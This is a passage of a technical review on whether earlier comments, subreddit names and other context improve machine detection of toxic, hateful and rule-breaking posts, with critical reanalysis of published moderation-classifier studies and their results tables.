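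Training a separate model for each community is the most resource-intensive option. *SLM-Mod* (2024) recommends small language models trained on one subreddit's moderation decisions, partly because moderators can update them as norms change. In *MoMoE* (2025), Goyal, Zhan and colleagues built such models for seven large subreddits, using 10,000 comments from each and including the parent comment as context. They used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. But few subreddits could supply that many labelled comments, and a new one has no removal history.

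For subreddits without their own model, Goyal and colleagues combined the seven existing models. In one version, a classifier weights each model by how closely a comment resembles those from that model's subreddit. Suppose the baking comment gets weights of 0.6 for r/AskReddit, 0.3 for r/science and 0.1 for r/anime. If only the r/AskReddit and r/anime models vote to remove it, their weights add up to 0.7, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the system recommends removal.

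Hebert and colleagues also trained one model per community. These models had squared errors of 0.34 to 0.49, less than half the 1.066 of the model trained on all four communities. They conclude that r/IAmA, where celebrities answer questions, benefited most. But 92% of its comments have label 0, and always predicting its average label would give an error of only 0.11.

### The token budget

Every encoder has a maximum input length, and the comments, rule and question in a prompt must all fit within it. He and colleagues kept at most six comments per thread, which covers more than 90% of NormVio in full. About 85% of the comments have fewer than 55 tokens, so they allowed 330 tokens for six comments and roughly 30 for the prompt's wording. They chose a window of 384 tokens to fit this total of about 360.

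With six comments, the fixed phrases and the labels "Comment 1" to "Comment 6" take about 40 of the tokens allowed for wording, which leaves 14 for the subreddit's name and the rule. Most threads are shorter and fit. The average NormVio comment has 34 words and follows 2.8 earlier comments, counting the post, so a typical thread needs around half the window. Overflows usually come from one long comment, often the post.

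When an input is too long, many programs cut off the end by default, which in this prompt would delete the question and then the target. It is safer to shorten the history instead. In the recurrent design, the history doesn't take space from the target, because He and colleagues gave each comment its own 128 tokens, but the subreddit's name and the rule have to be repeated with every comment.

### What the latest comments leave out

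When a thread had more than six comments, He and colleagues kept the latest six, which dropped the opening post. If the input had room for only two comments, it would leave out comment 1 of the baking thread. "Some people should stay away from ovens" could then be a general joke about kitchen safety, and agreeing with it would be harmless. Without the post, a model also has less evidence about whether a comment is off-topic.

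Cutting the history removes more context for some rules than for others. Park et al. found that about half of spam violations occur in the post or a direct reply to it, so there is hardly any history to cut. Harassment, incivility and trolling come later in conversations. In He et al., longer histories did not improve results, but fewer than 10% of the threads had more than six comments, so the test could hardly have shown a benefit.

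A system can also choose comments by their role in the thread. *Graphically Speaking* keeps the post, the full path to the target comment, the five highest-scoring replies to the post and the highest-scoring reply to each of those. This imitates what Reddit shows a user by default. The resulting graphs have a median of nine comments and a maximum of 25.

Longer windows make much of this selection unnecessary. Longformer, an encoder that saves computation by comparing most tokens only with nearby ones, accepts 4,096 tokens, enough for more than 70 comments of 55 tokens each. Current large language models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens. The Reddit conversations in *Graphically Speaking* average 22 comments, or about 1,200 tokens at that length, and a conversation with 400 comments would need about 22,000. A model may still make poor use of a thread that fits in its window. In *Graphically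 Speaking*, a Longformer given the joined comments did no better than BERT given the target comment alone.

Computation then becomes the main constraint. Judging each comment in a 400-comment thread alone means processing 22,000 tokens in total. Judging each one together with everything posted before it means processing about 4.4 million, or 200 times as many, unless the software reuses its work on the text that successive inputs share.

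## Whether earlier comments improve toxicity and hate-speech detection

Processing a whole thread takes far more computation than processing one comment, and the best-known test of whether earlier comments make toxicity detection more accurate found no gain. Pavlopoulos and colleagues used two sets of 10,000 Wikipedia comments, one labelled by people who saw the parent comment and the other by people who did not. They trained each classifier on one of the sets and tested all of them on labels made with the parent in view. BERT without the parent as input had a ROC AUC of 75.9 when trained on labels made without the parent in view and 73.5 when trained on labels made with it. The versions of BERT that also received the parent scored between 73.3 and 74.6. A bidirectional LSTM, which is a simpler network, scored between 56 and 58 with or without the parent, close to the result of guessing.

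Two classifiers with much more training data did better. Perspective scored 79.3 on the target comment alone and 81.9 when the researchers joined the parent comment's text to it. The same change raised the score of a BERT model trained on 100,000 news comments from 78.1 to 81.7. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that they had no evidence that context helps.

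Earlier work was more hopeful, but its evidence was weak. *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (Gao, 2017) reported that using context improved hate-speech detection in news comments by 3 to 5 points of F1, with a logistic regression and a neural network. The roughly 1,500 comments came from discussions of only ten Fox News articles, a single annotator labelled most of them, and the context included the commenter's username. With so few discussions, a classifier can learn who posts hate instead of how a comment relates to its setting.

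### What 30 toxic comments can show

Each of Pavlopoulos and colleagues' test sets held 2,000 comments, only about 30 of them toxic. With so few toxic comments, a ROC AUC score of 79 has a standard error of about 5 points by the usual formula. Two versions of a classifier share much of this error when they judge the same comments. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3 points. A gain would then have to exceed 7 points to pass a one-sided test at the 1% level, the threshold used in the paper.

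The researchers averaged their scores over five random splits of the data, but this helps only partly because every split draws on the same 151 toxic comments. Under the same assumption, even a test on all 151 at once would require a gain of about 3.3 points, and the observed gains were 2.6 and 3.6. The results therefore make a very large benefit unlikely but do not rule out a modest one.

BERT without the parent comment scored slightly higher when trained on labels made without context than on labels made in context, even though the first set had about 35 toxic comments and the second about 90. This is probably chance, so a difference of two or three points means little in this experiment.

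### Perspective on context-sensitive comments

Xenos and colleagues argued that averaging over random comments hides the benefit of context, because so few comments are context-sensitive. They ran Perspective on the news comments they had relabelled, with and without the parent comment's text. They measured mean absolute error, the average distance between Perspective's score and the share of raters who called the comment toxic after seeing the parent. Over all comments, adding the parent made no visible difference. It clearly lowered the error on comments where seeing the parent had changed the share of raters who called the comment toxic by at least 20 percentage points. As the researchers raised this cut-off, the error rose both with and without the parent, probably because Perspective had learned from raters who saw no context.

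This fits the idea that context helps a classifier where it changes human judgement, but there is another possible explanation. Seeing the parent lowered people's toxicity ratings for these comments much more often than it raised them. Anything that lowers Perspective's score therefore tends to reduce the error on this subset, even a harmless parent that dilutes the rude words in the target. The end of many target comments may also have been cut off, if Perspective's limit of 501 characters already applied and the parent came first. A parent and target together averaged about 125 words, or some 700 characters.

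Pairing each target comment with an unrelated parent comment of similar length would distinguish between these explanations. Xenos and colleagues tried artificial parent comments, both toxic and harmless, but report only that the error still rose with context sensitivity.

Xenos and colleagues' BERT-based model for predicting context sensitivity reached a ROC AUC of 80.5 at picking out comments that context makes clearly less toxic. The area under its precision-recall curve, a stricter measure when such comments are rare, was 42, compared with 13 for random guessing. Adding the parent comment to the input did not improve the model. Xenos and colleagues suggest that it is often clear from the target comment alone that its meaning depends on context, as with "NO!!". A simpler reason may also be that context can make a comment look much less toxic only if the comment looks toxic on its own,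 so a model that recognises rude wording can already narrow down the candidates. A site could use such a model to choose which comments to send, together with their parents, to moderators or to a classifier that needs more computation.

### New labels or new input

Menini and colleagues report much lower scores with context than without it. When BERT received single tweets, labeled by workers who had also seen them without context, macro F1 was 89.3. When BERT also received the earlier tweets and the labels came from workers who had read them, macro F1 was between 75.6 and 76.6. On the abusive tweets alone, F1 fell from 82.6 to between 55 and 57. The number of earlier tweets in the input made no significant difference.

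This comparison changes both the labels and the input. In-context labels include fewer abusive tweets, so Menini and colleagues cut both datasets to 800 abusive and 6,456 harmless tweets. The gap remained, with 90.3 for single tweets and 76.6 to 78.3 with context. But they did not test BERT on in-context labels without the earlier tweets, and only that test would show what the earlier tweets contributed.

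Bourgeade, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Humans Need Context, What About Machines?*, later made this comparison on the 4,949 tweets they could still retrieve. On in-context labels, their model had a macro F1 of 77.0 without context, 76.0 with the parent tweet, 77.0 with the tweet that opened the thread, and 75.2 with both, so the earlier tweets made little difference. Without context, the model did about as well on these labels as Menini and colleagues' BERT had done with context, although the scores are not strictly comparable because the two papers used different base models and different subsets of the tweets. Most of the drop of about 13 points therefore seems to come from the labels, which are harder to predict from swearing alone.

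Twitter threads may also be a poor source of context. Menini and colleagues point out that deleted messages leave gaps, so the preceding tweet in their data is not always the one the user was answering.

### Gains on hate speech

Yu and colleagues had many more relevant examples, because about half of their Reddit comments were hate or counter-hate. They trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and tested it on about 710 comments. Adding the parent comment to the input raised weighted F1, which averages the classes in proportion to their size, from 58 to 61. F1 rose from 56 to 59 for hate, from 69 to 70 for neutral comments, and from 38 to 44 for counter-hate.

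Yu and colleagues describe the gain from context as significant in their abstract, but they do not mark this plain comparison as significant in the paper. They also improved their models by adding 2,095 comments with less reliable labels and by training first on a dataset about agreement and disagreement. Their significance tests compare each improved model with the plainest context-blind model, so they measure the combined effect of the parent comment and the additional training. When both models have all the additional training, weighted F1 is 64 with the parent comment and 61 without it.

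Adding the parent comment raised scores by two or three points in all four like-for-like comparisons. This makes a real gain more likely, although all four use the same test comments. For counter-hate, additional training helped more than the parent comment did. It raised the score from 38 to 51 without the parent comment, while adding the parent comment without the extra training raised it to 44.

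Pérez, Luque and colleagues (2022) provide stronger evidence in *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection*. They collected 56,869 replies to tweets by five Argentinian news outlets, all linked to articles that mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic or related terms. They chose articles that had attracted at least two comments with slurs, then sampled from all the replies to those articles. Annotators saw the outlet's tweet and the full article, and 8,715 replies (15%) received a hateful label from at least two of them. The researchers kept only direct replies, so the outlet's tweet was both the parent and the opening post.

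They used BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, after further training on millions of comments from the same source. These are averages over ten runs:

| Input | Precision | Recall | F1 on hateful replies | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply alone | 71.8 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 79.8 |
| Reply and outlet's tweet | 74.8 | 65.3 | 69.7 | 82.2 |
| Reply, tweet and article | 72.8 | 64.1 | 68.1 | 81.3 |

For every 100 hateful replies, adding the tweet helped the classifier find about five more and reduced false alarms from about 24 to 22. Adding the article as well made the results worse than with the tweet alone, perhaps because most of an article is irrelevant to a particular reply. With the tweet alone, F1 on the hateful class rose by 4.2 points and macro F1 by 2.4, although the abstract reports the 4.2-point gain as macro F1.

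The test set contained 11,343 replies to 248 articles absent from the training data. If hateful replies were as common there as in the whole dataset, the test set included roughly 1,700 of them, compared with about 30 toxic comments in each of Pavlopoulos and colleagues' test sets. The standard deviation of F1 between runs was at most 0.6 points, so random variation in training does not explain the gain.

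Pérez and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Pavlopoulos and colleagues partly because the earlier study used the entire preceding conversation. In fact, the earlier study's classifiers received only the parent comment. The number of hateful examples is a more plausible reason. The type of context probably matters too, because a news headline often names the people a reply attacks.

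A headline can also help a classifier without clarifying the reply. If replies to crime stories often attack criminals, the classifier can learn to rate every reply to such a story as more likely to be hateful. Keeping the test articles out of training does not prevent this, because the same topics recur in other articles. Testing a classifier that receives only the headline would show how much of the gain comes from the topic.

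### Joining the comments or encoding them separately

Some of the disappointing results might come from how classifiers receive the context. Bourgeade and colleagues suspect that a long parent or opening post fills the input with irrelevant words, which they call "distractors". They therefore compared joining the context and target into one input with two designs that encode the context separately. One uses BART, whose encoder processes the context and whose decoder processes the target and can use the encoder's output. The other compresses the whole context into one vector and places it before the target's words, as if it were an additional word.

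They tested these designs on five binary tasks. Three use existing English datasets: the Contextual Abuse Dataset from Reddit, Yu and colleagues' comments, and Menini and colleagues' tweets. The other two use 5,357 new French tweets, labelled for hate speech and for stereotypes about immigrants. The table gives macro F1 scores. Its last column shows the best score that either separate design achieved with any available context.

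| Task | Target alone | Parent joined to target | Best separate design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse on Reddit | 71.1 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Hate in Reddit comments found through hate words | 69.1 | 67.4 | 69.5 |
| Abuse on Twitter | 77.0 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Hate in French tweets | 54.8 | 55.7 | 77.9 |
| Stereotypes in French tweets | 63.4 | 65.6 | 70.0 |

Joining the parent comment to the target comment lowered the score on all three English tasks and raised it slightly on the two French ones. Encoding the context separately looks better on four of the five tasks, but the comparison is unfair. The English models without context started from a version of RoBERTa already trained on toxic language, while the models that encode context separately started from ordinary RoBERTa or BART. The last column also reports the best of up to six results, which favours separate encoding even if it has no real advantage.

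The 23-point gain on French hate speech is the least convincing. Labelling every tweet harmless would give a macro F1 of about 48, so the context-blind model, at 54.8, had hardly learned the task. BART scored 77.5 when given the opening tweet but detected no hateful tweets when given the parent tweet. This failure suggests unstable training on a small dataset with only 409 hateful tweets. BART might also have scored well above 54.8 without any context.

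For abuse on Reddit, Bourgeade and colleagues trained a version of the single-vector design in which the words "[No Context]" always replaced the context. This version would be a fair baseline for the two-point gain, but they used it only to study errors. They also looked for evidence that long contexts cause mistakes and found no correlation between text length and the models' predictions. Distractors remain a plausible explanation, but these experiments do not establish it.

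### Results from 2025 and 2026

The newest direct comparison again shows almost no average gain. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) collected 7,388 parent-reply pairs, mostly from Twitter, with some from Reddit and the far-right platform Gab. About 84% are in English and the rest in Danish. Annotators judged whether each reply was hateful, whether it was constructive, and whether it agreed with the parent. Each classifier learned all three tasks at once, from either the reply alone or the parent and reply joined together.

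The best model, multilingual-e5-large, had an average F1 of 82.0 with the parent and 81.6 without it. Its scores for hate (86) and constructive speech (88) did not change, and its score for agreement rose from 71 to 72. These figures average over all labels, most of which are negative. F1 on the hateful replies themselves was much lower and did not always move in the same direction:

| Model | Average F1, reply alone | Average F1, with parent | F1 on hateful replies, reply alone | F1 on hateful replies, with parent |
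|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 81.6 | 82.0 | 65 | 67 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 81.3 | 81.6 | 63 | 62 |
| Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa-base | 80.6 | 78.6 | 58 | 53 |
| mmBERT-base | 79.0 | 79.3 | 55 | 37 |

Dencker and colleagues describe adding the parent comment as marginally improving three models and making the fourth worse. But on hateful replies, three of the four models got worse. The score for mmBERT on these replies fell by 18 points, although its average score rose slightly.

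The small gain for agreement is surprising, because annotators cannot judge whether a reply agrees with its parent without knowing the parent. Replies must often show agreement or disagreement in their own wording, for example by starting with "No". The best context-blind model reaches an average F1 of 71 on this task, whereas always answering "disagree", the most common label, would give only about 21.

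None of these differences is precise, and an average gain of 0.4 points is too small to distinguish from chance. Dencker and colleagues describe training and validation sets but no separate test set, and they used the validation set, about 1,480 pairs, to choose the models. Agreement between annotators was also modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 for hate in the English data.

*Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger benefit from context, but its data cannot support that claim. The study used 153,144 Twitter replies and added information about each reply's recipient, including their tweet and account. BERT's F1 rose from 70 with the reply's text alone to 82 with the best combination of inputs. Adding only the parent tweet's text left BERT at 70 and lowered the scores of all three simpler models, in one case from 84 to 73.

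The gain came from other features, many of which describe the reply itself, such as its length and how negative its wording is. These were among the most important features in an analysis with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Information about the recipient's account contributed little or nothing. The parent's text did not help because the labels came from Perspective, which had scored each reply without its parent. Additional features can help a model predict Perspective's scores, but this experiment cannot establish whether the parent helps a model recognise abuse.

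Context can also be background knowledge instead of earlier comments. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write a short explanation of the people, events and implied meanings in each post, then gave a small classifier both the post and the explanation. Macro F1 rose from 72 to 75 on 21,480 tweets from hate-group accounts, where most of the hate is implicit, and from 79 to 85 on memes that may be misogynous.

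The best method encoded the post and the explanation separately, then concatenated the two vectors. Joining the texts before encoding them scored 73 on the tweets. The single-vector design from Bourgeade and colleagues scored 71, below the score without context, but it had been their best design for detecting abuse on Reddit, so no one way of combining the texts is best everywhere.

Some of the gain may come from Gemini's own judgement of the posts. Brook and Markov asked it for neutral background without mentioning hate speech, but its explanation of what a meme implies can come close to judging whether the meme is hateful. When they asked Gemini to classify the memes directly, it scored 86, slightly more than the classifier that used its explanations. It scored only 70 on the tweets, so its explanations were more useful there than its direct answers.

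### Which comments gain

Only replies can gain from earlier comments, and they gain most when their text omits something the label depends on. Yu and colleagues examined the errors that their model stopped making when it received the parent comment. In 48% of them, the reply lacked necessary information. For example, "No, they can't, but for some reason they keep trying" reads as an insult to women only after the question "Women can hover?" Another 27% involved negation, and 19% involved sarcasm or irony. In 8%, the reply was hateful but contained no swear word.

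In Yu and colleagues' plain comparison, including the parent comment improved detection of counter-hate more than detection of hate, probably because counter-hate is defined by its relation to the parent. When Bourgeade and colleagues merged counter-hate with neutral comments, joining the parent to the target comment lowered macro F1 by 1.7 points. A site that only needs to separate hate from everything else may therefore gain less from earlier comments than one that also needs to identify counter-hate.

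Context can also help more when the labels are finer. Pérez and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of eight groups a reply attacked and whether it called for action. Adding the outlet's tweet to the input raised macro F1 from 55.1 to 61.3, a larger gain than in the binary task. F1 rose by 17 points for hate against criminals, 12 for hate against LGBTI people, 8 for hate based on social class and almost 7 for racism. It rose least for hate based on appearance or politics.

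Examples help explain these differences. "This is great, an example to others" is harmless praise in most settings, but here it was a reply to news that neighbours had beaten a suspected car thief to death. Hateful remarks about someone's weight or political party are usually recognisable without context. When a headline mentions a transgender footballer, the classifier can also infer which group a hateful reply is likely to attack, so part of the gain may again come from the topic. Even with context, the classifier did poorly on hate against women, LGBTI people and the poor.

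Sometimes the useful context is a post other than the parent. In the French tweets, Bourgeade and colleagues noticed that hate speech tended to answer the parent directly, while stereotypes tended to refer to the subject that the opening tweet had introduced. They also cite Markov and Daelemans's 2022 study of Facebook comments, in which the directly preceding comment did not help to detect hate speech, but the original post and comments that human annotators had marked as relevant did.

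### How a hostile parent can mislead a classifier

Including the parent comment can give a detector hostile words that the person replying didn't write. In one example from Yu and colleagues, annotators considered the reply "I have lost all respect for her" neutral. The parent had cursed the same woman and her "cronies", and the best model labelled the reply as hate, probably because the writer seemed to agree with the parent. Agreeing with a hostile comment can itself be hateful, as in the baking thread above, but a person can share a low opinion of someone without joining in the abuse.

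A hostile parent comment can also lead a model to mistake hate for counter-hate. In Yu and colleagues' data, counter-hate tended to follow parents with more profanity and negative words than hate did, and it contained more question marks. A model can learn this pattern and apply it to an insult. One user replied to "Men are the ones that made inequality" by asking whether the writer got paid to be stupid on the internet. The annotators labelled the reply hate, but the model labelled it counter-hate.

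In a sample of 200 errors by the best model, 27% involved rhetorical questions like this one and 28% involved negation. One user replied to another's complaint about white men with "Don't forget male isn't a gender, it's a disease". The model labelled this reply as counter-hate too. If a moderation system exempts counter-speech from removal, such errors would also exempt hateful replies.

Adding text to a tweet can make a classifier miss hate, even when the added text is not hostile. Brook and Markov's best classifier, which used added explanations, missed 158 hateful tweets that the version without them had caught, including some that openly called for violence. The explanations averaged 78 tokens and the tweets 17, so a calm description could outweigh a short threat. The classifier also flagged 187 harmless tweets that the simpler version had passed. One warned readers against joining the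 "groypers", a far-right movement whose name the explanation had linked to hateful ideologies.

Large language models have a related problem with exchanges between two people. In Yue's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of harmless news comments that did not contain "you" or one of its forms, but 51% of those that contained four or more such words. It called "You're lecturing a fence post" toxic and "They're lecturing a fence post" not toxic. Even showing the model the parent comment, which makes clear that "you" is just the person being replied to, did not correct this.

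Haiku's false rise in toxicity with reply depth became steeper when it also saw the parent comment. Among replies, the gap between its trend and the human trend grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level. Claude Sonnet 5.5's gap stayed at about 1.4. The Qwen model showed almost no gap when it received replies alone but developed one when it also received the parent comments.

Yue then replaced "you" with "they" to test whether the word itself caused the errors. When Haiku saw each comment alone, this removed about two thirds of the gap. When it also saw the parent, rewriting both comments removed only a quarter of the gap among replies in which either comment addressed someone. For Sonnet, the same change removed about half. With the parent in view, the pronoun therefore explained only part of the gap for both models, perhaps because two people addressing each other resembles a quarrel.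 Where both comments addressed someone, Haiku flagged 36% of harmless direct replies to a thread's first comment and 50% of harmless replies at least five levels down. After the rewriting, it flagged 30% and 41%.

Toxicity that is apparent only in context is unlikely to explain Haiku's additional flags. Most of the human labels came from raters who had not seen the parent comments and may have missed such toxicity, but the raters who did see the parent comments called fewer comments toxic. The error can also occur when the parent comment is not toxic. A polite disagreement that continues for several replies may be enough to cause it.

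## Thread history and subreddit name in detecting Reddit rule violations

Moderators also remove content that is neither toxic nor hateful. Most of the evidence on how well classifiers detect the full range of rule violations comes from NormVio, a dataset that Park and colleagues built from English-language Reddit threads. They tested both the thread history and the subreddit's name as context for the same comments.

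### How NormVio links removals to rules

To find removed comments and the rule each one broke, Park and colleagues started from moderators' public explanations. They collected each moderator's latest 500 comments in the 100,000 subreddits with the most subscribers. From these, they kept replies to removed comments if the reply cited a rule's number ("this comment violates Rule 2") or repeated the rule's exact wording. They then searched Pushshift, an archive of Reddit, for the removed text. They recovered 20,137 comments and could not recover another 20,727.

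NormVio also includes 31,875 comments that moderators had left up. Each removed comment is matched with up to two of these, taken from the same post and from threads of similar length. This makes NormVio a stricter test of context than the Argentinian news replies described above, because a detector cannot use the post alone to identify the removed comments and can learn little from thread length.

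Each removed comment also takes the type of the rule that its moderator cited, and some rules have more than one type. To identify these types, Park and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on 3,789 rules that Fiesler and colleagues had sorted by hand. The classifiers recognise 21 types, which Park and colleagues then merged into nine. "Content", for example, combines rules about low-quality posts, spoilers and sexual or shocking material, while "meta-rules" concern voting, moderators' decisions and the reddiquette. The classifiers' macro F1 averages 75 over the 21 types and is only 68 for harassment.

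NormVio covers only removals that moderators explained publicly. Moderators often remove comments without explanation, and the cases they do explain may be milder or more arguable. Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) add in *Asking For It* that the dataset contains only a few of each community's rules, because a rule appears only if a moderator cited it in public.

Other researchers can rebuild the dataset only in part. To protect users' privacy, the repository, *Code and data for "Detecting Community Norm Violations in Online Conversations"* (Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2021), contains comment IDs without the text, along with a script that looks for the text in Pushshift. Its section on training the detection models contains only the words "To be added". Samory and colleagues worked with 50,732 of the 52,012 comments and wrote that they could not restore rules that were cut short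 in the released data.

### Four inputs and nine classifiers

Park and colleagues trained a BERT classifier for each of nine rule types. Each classifier had four versions, which received the comment alone, the comment with its thread history, the comment with the subreddit's name, or all three. They used 41,667 comments for training and 5,131 for testing, and averaged the scores over five runs.

A classifier for one rule type, such as harassment, has to return "no" both for comments that moderators left up and for those they removed for other reasons, such as spam, bad formatting or incivility. Context can therefore improve its performance by showing that a comment is acceptable or that the moderators would cite a different rule.

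The best model reached a macro F1 of 78.64, averaged over the nine violation types. Adding the subreddit's name improved detection significantly for every type, and by 8.0 points for incivility, the most common one. Thread history helped with format and content violations, made almost no difference for incivility and harassment, and tended to lower the scores for trolling and meta-rules. A model with both inputs was not reliably better than one with the name alone.

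Park and colleagues show the scores for each rule type in a bar chart without printing the values. Samory and colleagues have since retrained the version that receives the comment and the subreddit's name, which they describe as the best of the four. Their scores for the nine types average 78.7, almost the same as the original figure, so they are a reasonable substitute for the missing values. The shares in the table come from Park and colleagues and add up to more than 100% because a rule can have several types.

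| Rule type | Share of rules | Share of removals | Macro F1 with comment and name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incivility | 14% | 51% | 85 |
| Harassment | 6% | 14% | 85 |
| Spam | 26% | 12% | 81 |
| Format | 26% | 7% | 80 |
| Content | 18% | 7% | 74 |
| Off-topic | 12% | 7% | 74 |
| Hate speech | 3% | 4% | 76 |
| Trolling | 3% | 4% | 72 |
| Meta-rules | 5% | 3% | 81 |

The match is imperfect because Samory and colleagues scored doxxing (publishing someone's private details) separately, at 66, whereas Park and colleagues counted it as harassment. Still, the table shows that the model does not simply do better on rule types with more examples. Meta-rules are the rarest type among the removals, yet the model detects violations of them about as well as it detects spam.

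### The claimed 50% improvement

Park and colleagues describe their best model as a 50% improvement over "context-insensitive baselines". The model scored 78.64, so the 50% improvement is a gain of about 26 points over a baseline score of about 52. The two baselines behind this claim are Perspective, with a threshold tuned for each rule type, and a BERT model trained only on removals for incivility and hate speech. Neither was trained to recognize formatting violations or off-topic comments.

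A score of 52 is also close to the macro F1 of about 49 that a classifier would get by always answering "no", because most rule types apply to fewer than one in twenty test comments. The 50% improvement therefore compares a model trained for the task with models that had hardly learned most of it, and does not separate the effect of context from that of training on the right kind of removal.

The fair comparison is with the version that learned from the same removals but received only the comment. Park and colleagues don't report its average score, but they give its numbers of correct and incorrect decisions for two rule types, which are enough to calculate its scores on those types. They chose harassment because the subreddit's name helped most there, and format because thread history helped most there.

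| Test result | Harassment, comment alone | Harassment, with name | Format, comment alone | Format, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 39 of 205 | 144 of 205 | 45 of 190 | 65 of 190 |
| False alarms | 171 | 43 | 75 | 31 |
| Precision | 19% | 77% | 38% | 68% |
| F1 on violations | 18.8 | 73.5 | 29.0 | 45.5 |
| Macro F1 | 57.7 | 86.2 | 63.4 | 71.9 |

These gains are large even against the fair baseline. Adding the subreddit name raised the share of the harassment classifier's flags that were correct from one in five to three in four. Adding thread history also made the format classifier more precise, although it still missed two thirds of the violations. But these are the best cases for each input, and the 8-point gain on incivility better shows how much the name helps with the most common kind of removal.

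### What the subreddit's name adds

The harassment result looks surprising given how Park and colleagues chose the comments. Each removed comment comes from the same post, and therefore the same subreddit, as its counterparts. If every removed comment has one or two counterparts, between a third and a half of the comments from any subreddit are removals. A classifier given only the subreddit's name could hardly do better than guess which comments the moderators had removed.

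The subreddit name can still help in combination with the text. The same insult may be normal in one subreddit and unacceptable in another, and a classifier can learn this if it has seen enough comments from both. The name is also highly informative about which rule moderators cite when they remove something, because some subreddits have a rule against harassment and others have only a general rule about civility. Matching comments within posts does not reduce the name's usefulness for predicting the cited rule.

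Park and colleagues found clear evidence of this second effect in the harassment classifier's errors. Adding the subreddit name corrected 154 false alarms, and 106 of them (69%) were comments that moderators had removed for incivility. In one of these, a user of r/classicwow, a subreddit about an old version of World of Warcraft, told others to "get over it you stupid idiot". The comment-only model labelled this as harassment. The moderators had removed it under a rule that asks users to be civil and not to "attack or harass" others, which the dataset classifies as incivility. None of the subreddit's eight rules counts as a harassment rule, and Park and colleagues suspect that the model had learned this from the name.

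In all 106 cases, moderators did remove the comment that the comment-only model had flagged. Correcting its label would help a tool that has to explain a removal, but it would not change which comments a moderator should look at. At most 48 of the 154 corrections could have spared an acceptable comment from a false alarm, and some of those 48 comments may also have been removed under other rules. Adding the subreddit name also introduced new false alarms. The comment-only model made 171, of which 17 remained after the corrections. The model with the name made 43, so the other 26 must have been new.

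Part of the gain from the subreddit's name may also come from reproducing consistent mistakes in the labels. In the r/classicwow example, the moderators' rule explicitly mentions harassment. The incivility label came from the rule classifiers, and the harassment classifier was among the less accurate. If it missed the word "harass" in this rule, every comment removed under the rule has the same incomplete label. A model given the subreddit's name can learn this pattern, and He and colleagues report that r/classicwow supplies 2.1% of NormVio, or roughly 1,100 comments.

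Merging the nine types and testing each version only on whether moderators removed the comment would show how much the subreddit name helps predict removal. Park and colleagues report this test for the two baselines but not for their own models. The baseline trained on incivility and hate speech does much better on this test than the 50% claim suggests. It found 1,334 of the 2,014 removed comments and wrongly flagged 359 of the 3,117 others, for a macro F1 of 78.1, compared with 69.4 for Perspective's decisions.

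Samory and colleagues combined the nine retrained classifiers in the same way and got a macro F1 of 85. The seven-point advantage over the better baseline includes the benefits of both training on all rule types and using the subreddit name, and the two test sets differ slightly. The name therefore probably adds much less to the removal decision in NormVio than the 28 points it added for harassment.

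The subreddit name might help more on a live site, where it would also reflect how often each subreddit's moderators remove comments. NormVio doesn't show these differences in removal rates because it pairs every removed comment with one or two others from the same post.

### What the thread history adds

History helped the format classifier in a similar way, reducing its false alarms from 75 to 31. The most common false alarms it corrected were comments that moderators had removed for spam, such as the product link described earlier. For these comments too, context helped the classifier choose the right rule.

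Park and colleagues describe their results on incivility and harassment as consistent with those of Pavlopoulos and colleagues, who found no clear benefit from using the parent comment to detect toxicity. NormVio has many more examples and longer conversation histories than the earlier study. About half of its removals involve incivility, while only 1% of the Wikipedia comments in the earlier study were toxic, so a shortage of harmful examples is less likely to explain the weak effect. Many uncivil comments contain an insult that is clear without context.

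Park and colleagues attribute the lower scores on trolling and meta-rules to the additional weights. If they are right, thread history could still help detect violations of these rules, and a model trained on all rule types together should benefit from it.

### One to five earlier comments

He and colleagues trained such a model, CPL-NoViD, on NormVio. Its prompt always contains the subreddit's name and one rule, which is the rule the moderator cited when removing the comment or, if the comment was left up, when removing its counterpart. The model therefore never has to choose between rules and only predicts whether the moderators removed the comment.

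This makes the experiment a cleaner test of what history adds to the removal decision. He and colleagues varied the number of earlier comments from none to five, always keeping the most recent ones. They did the same with a recurrent model that also uses T5 and receives the subreddit name and the rule. The scores are averages over the nine rule types and three training runs.

| Earlier comments, at most | Prompt | Recurrent model |
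|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9 | 75.7 |
| 1 | 77.5 | 75.5 |
| 2 | 77.9 | 77.1 |
| 3 | 78.0 | 76.0 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| 5 | 78.2 | 77.8 |

Adding five earlier comments raises the prompt-based model's score by 2.3 points and the recurrent model's by 2.1. The two models process history so differently that these similar gains are unlikely to be accidental. Without history, they score almost the same, which suggests that the prompt's wording helps little by itself when training data is plentiful.

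Adding only the parent comment to the prompt raises the score by 1.6 points, about two thirds of the total gain. The recurrent model needs at least two earlier comments to improve. The difference may arise because only the prompt lets the model match individual words across comments. However, the recurrent model's scores rise and fall from row to row, so the exact point at which it starts to improve is uncertain.

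When a comment replies directly to the post, the post is both its parent and its only history. A higher limit cannot help with these comments, which may partly explain the small gains beyond the first comment.

### Which rule types gain from history

The average hides large differences between rule types. The next table shows how many points each design gained when the limit on earlier comments rose from zero to five.

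| Rule type | Prompt, without history | Prompt, gain | Recurrent model, gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 73.1 | +5.5 | +3.6 |
| Trolling | 72.5 | +5.0 | +1.2 |
| Meta-rules | 74.5 | +4.4 | +2.0 |
| Spam | 79.0 | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| Hate speech | 75.7 | +2.9 | +0.2 |
| Content | 69.8 | +2.4 | +4.8 |
| Harassment | 80.4 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
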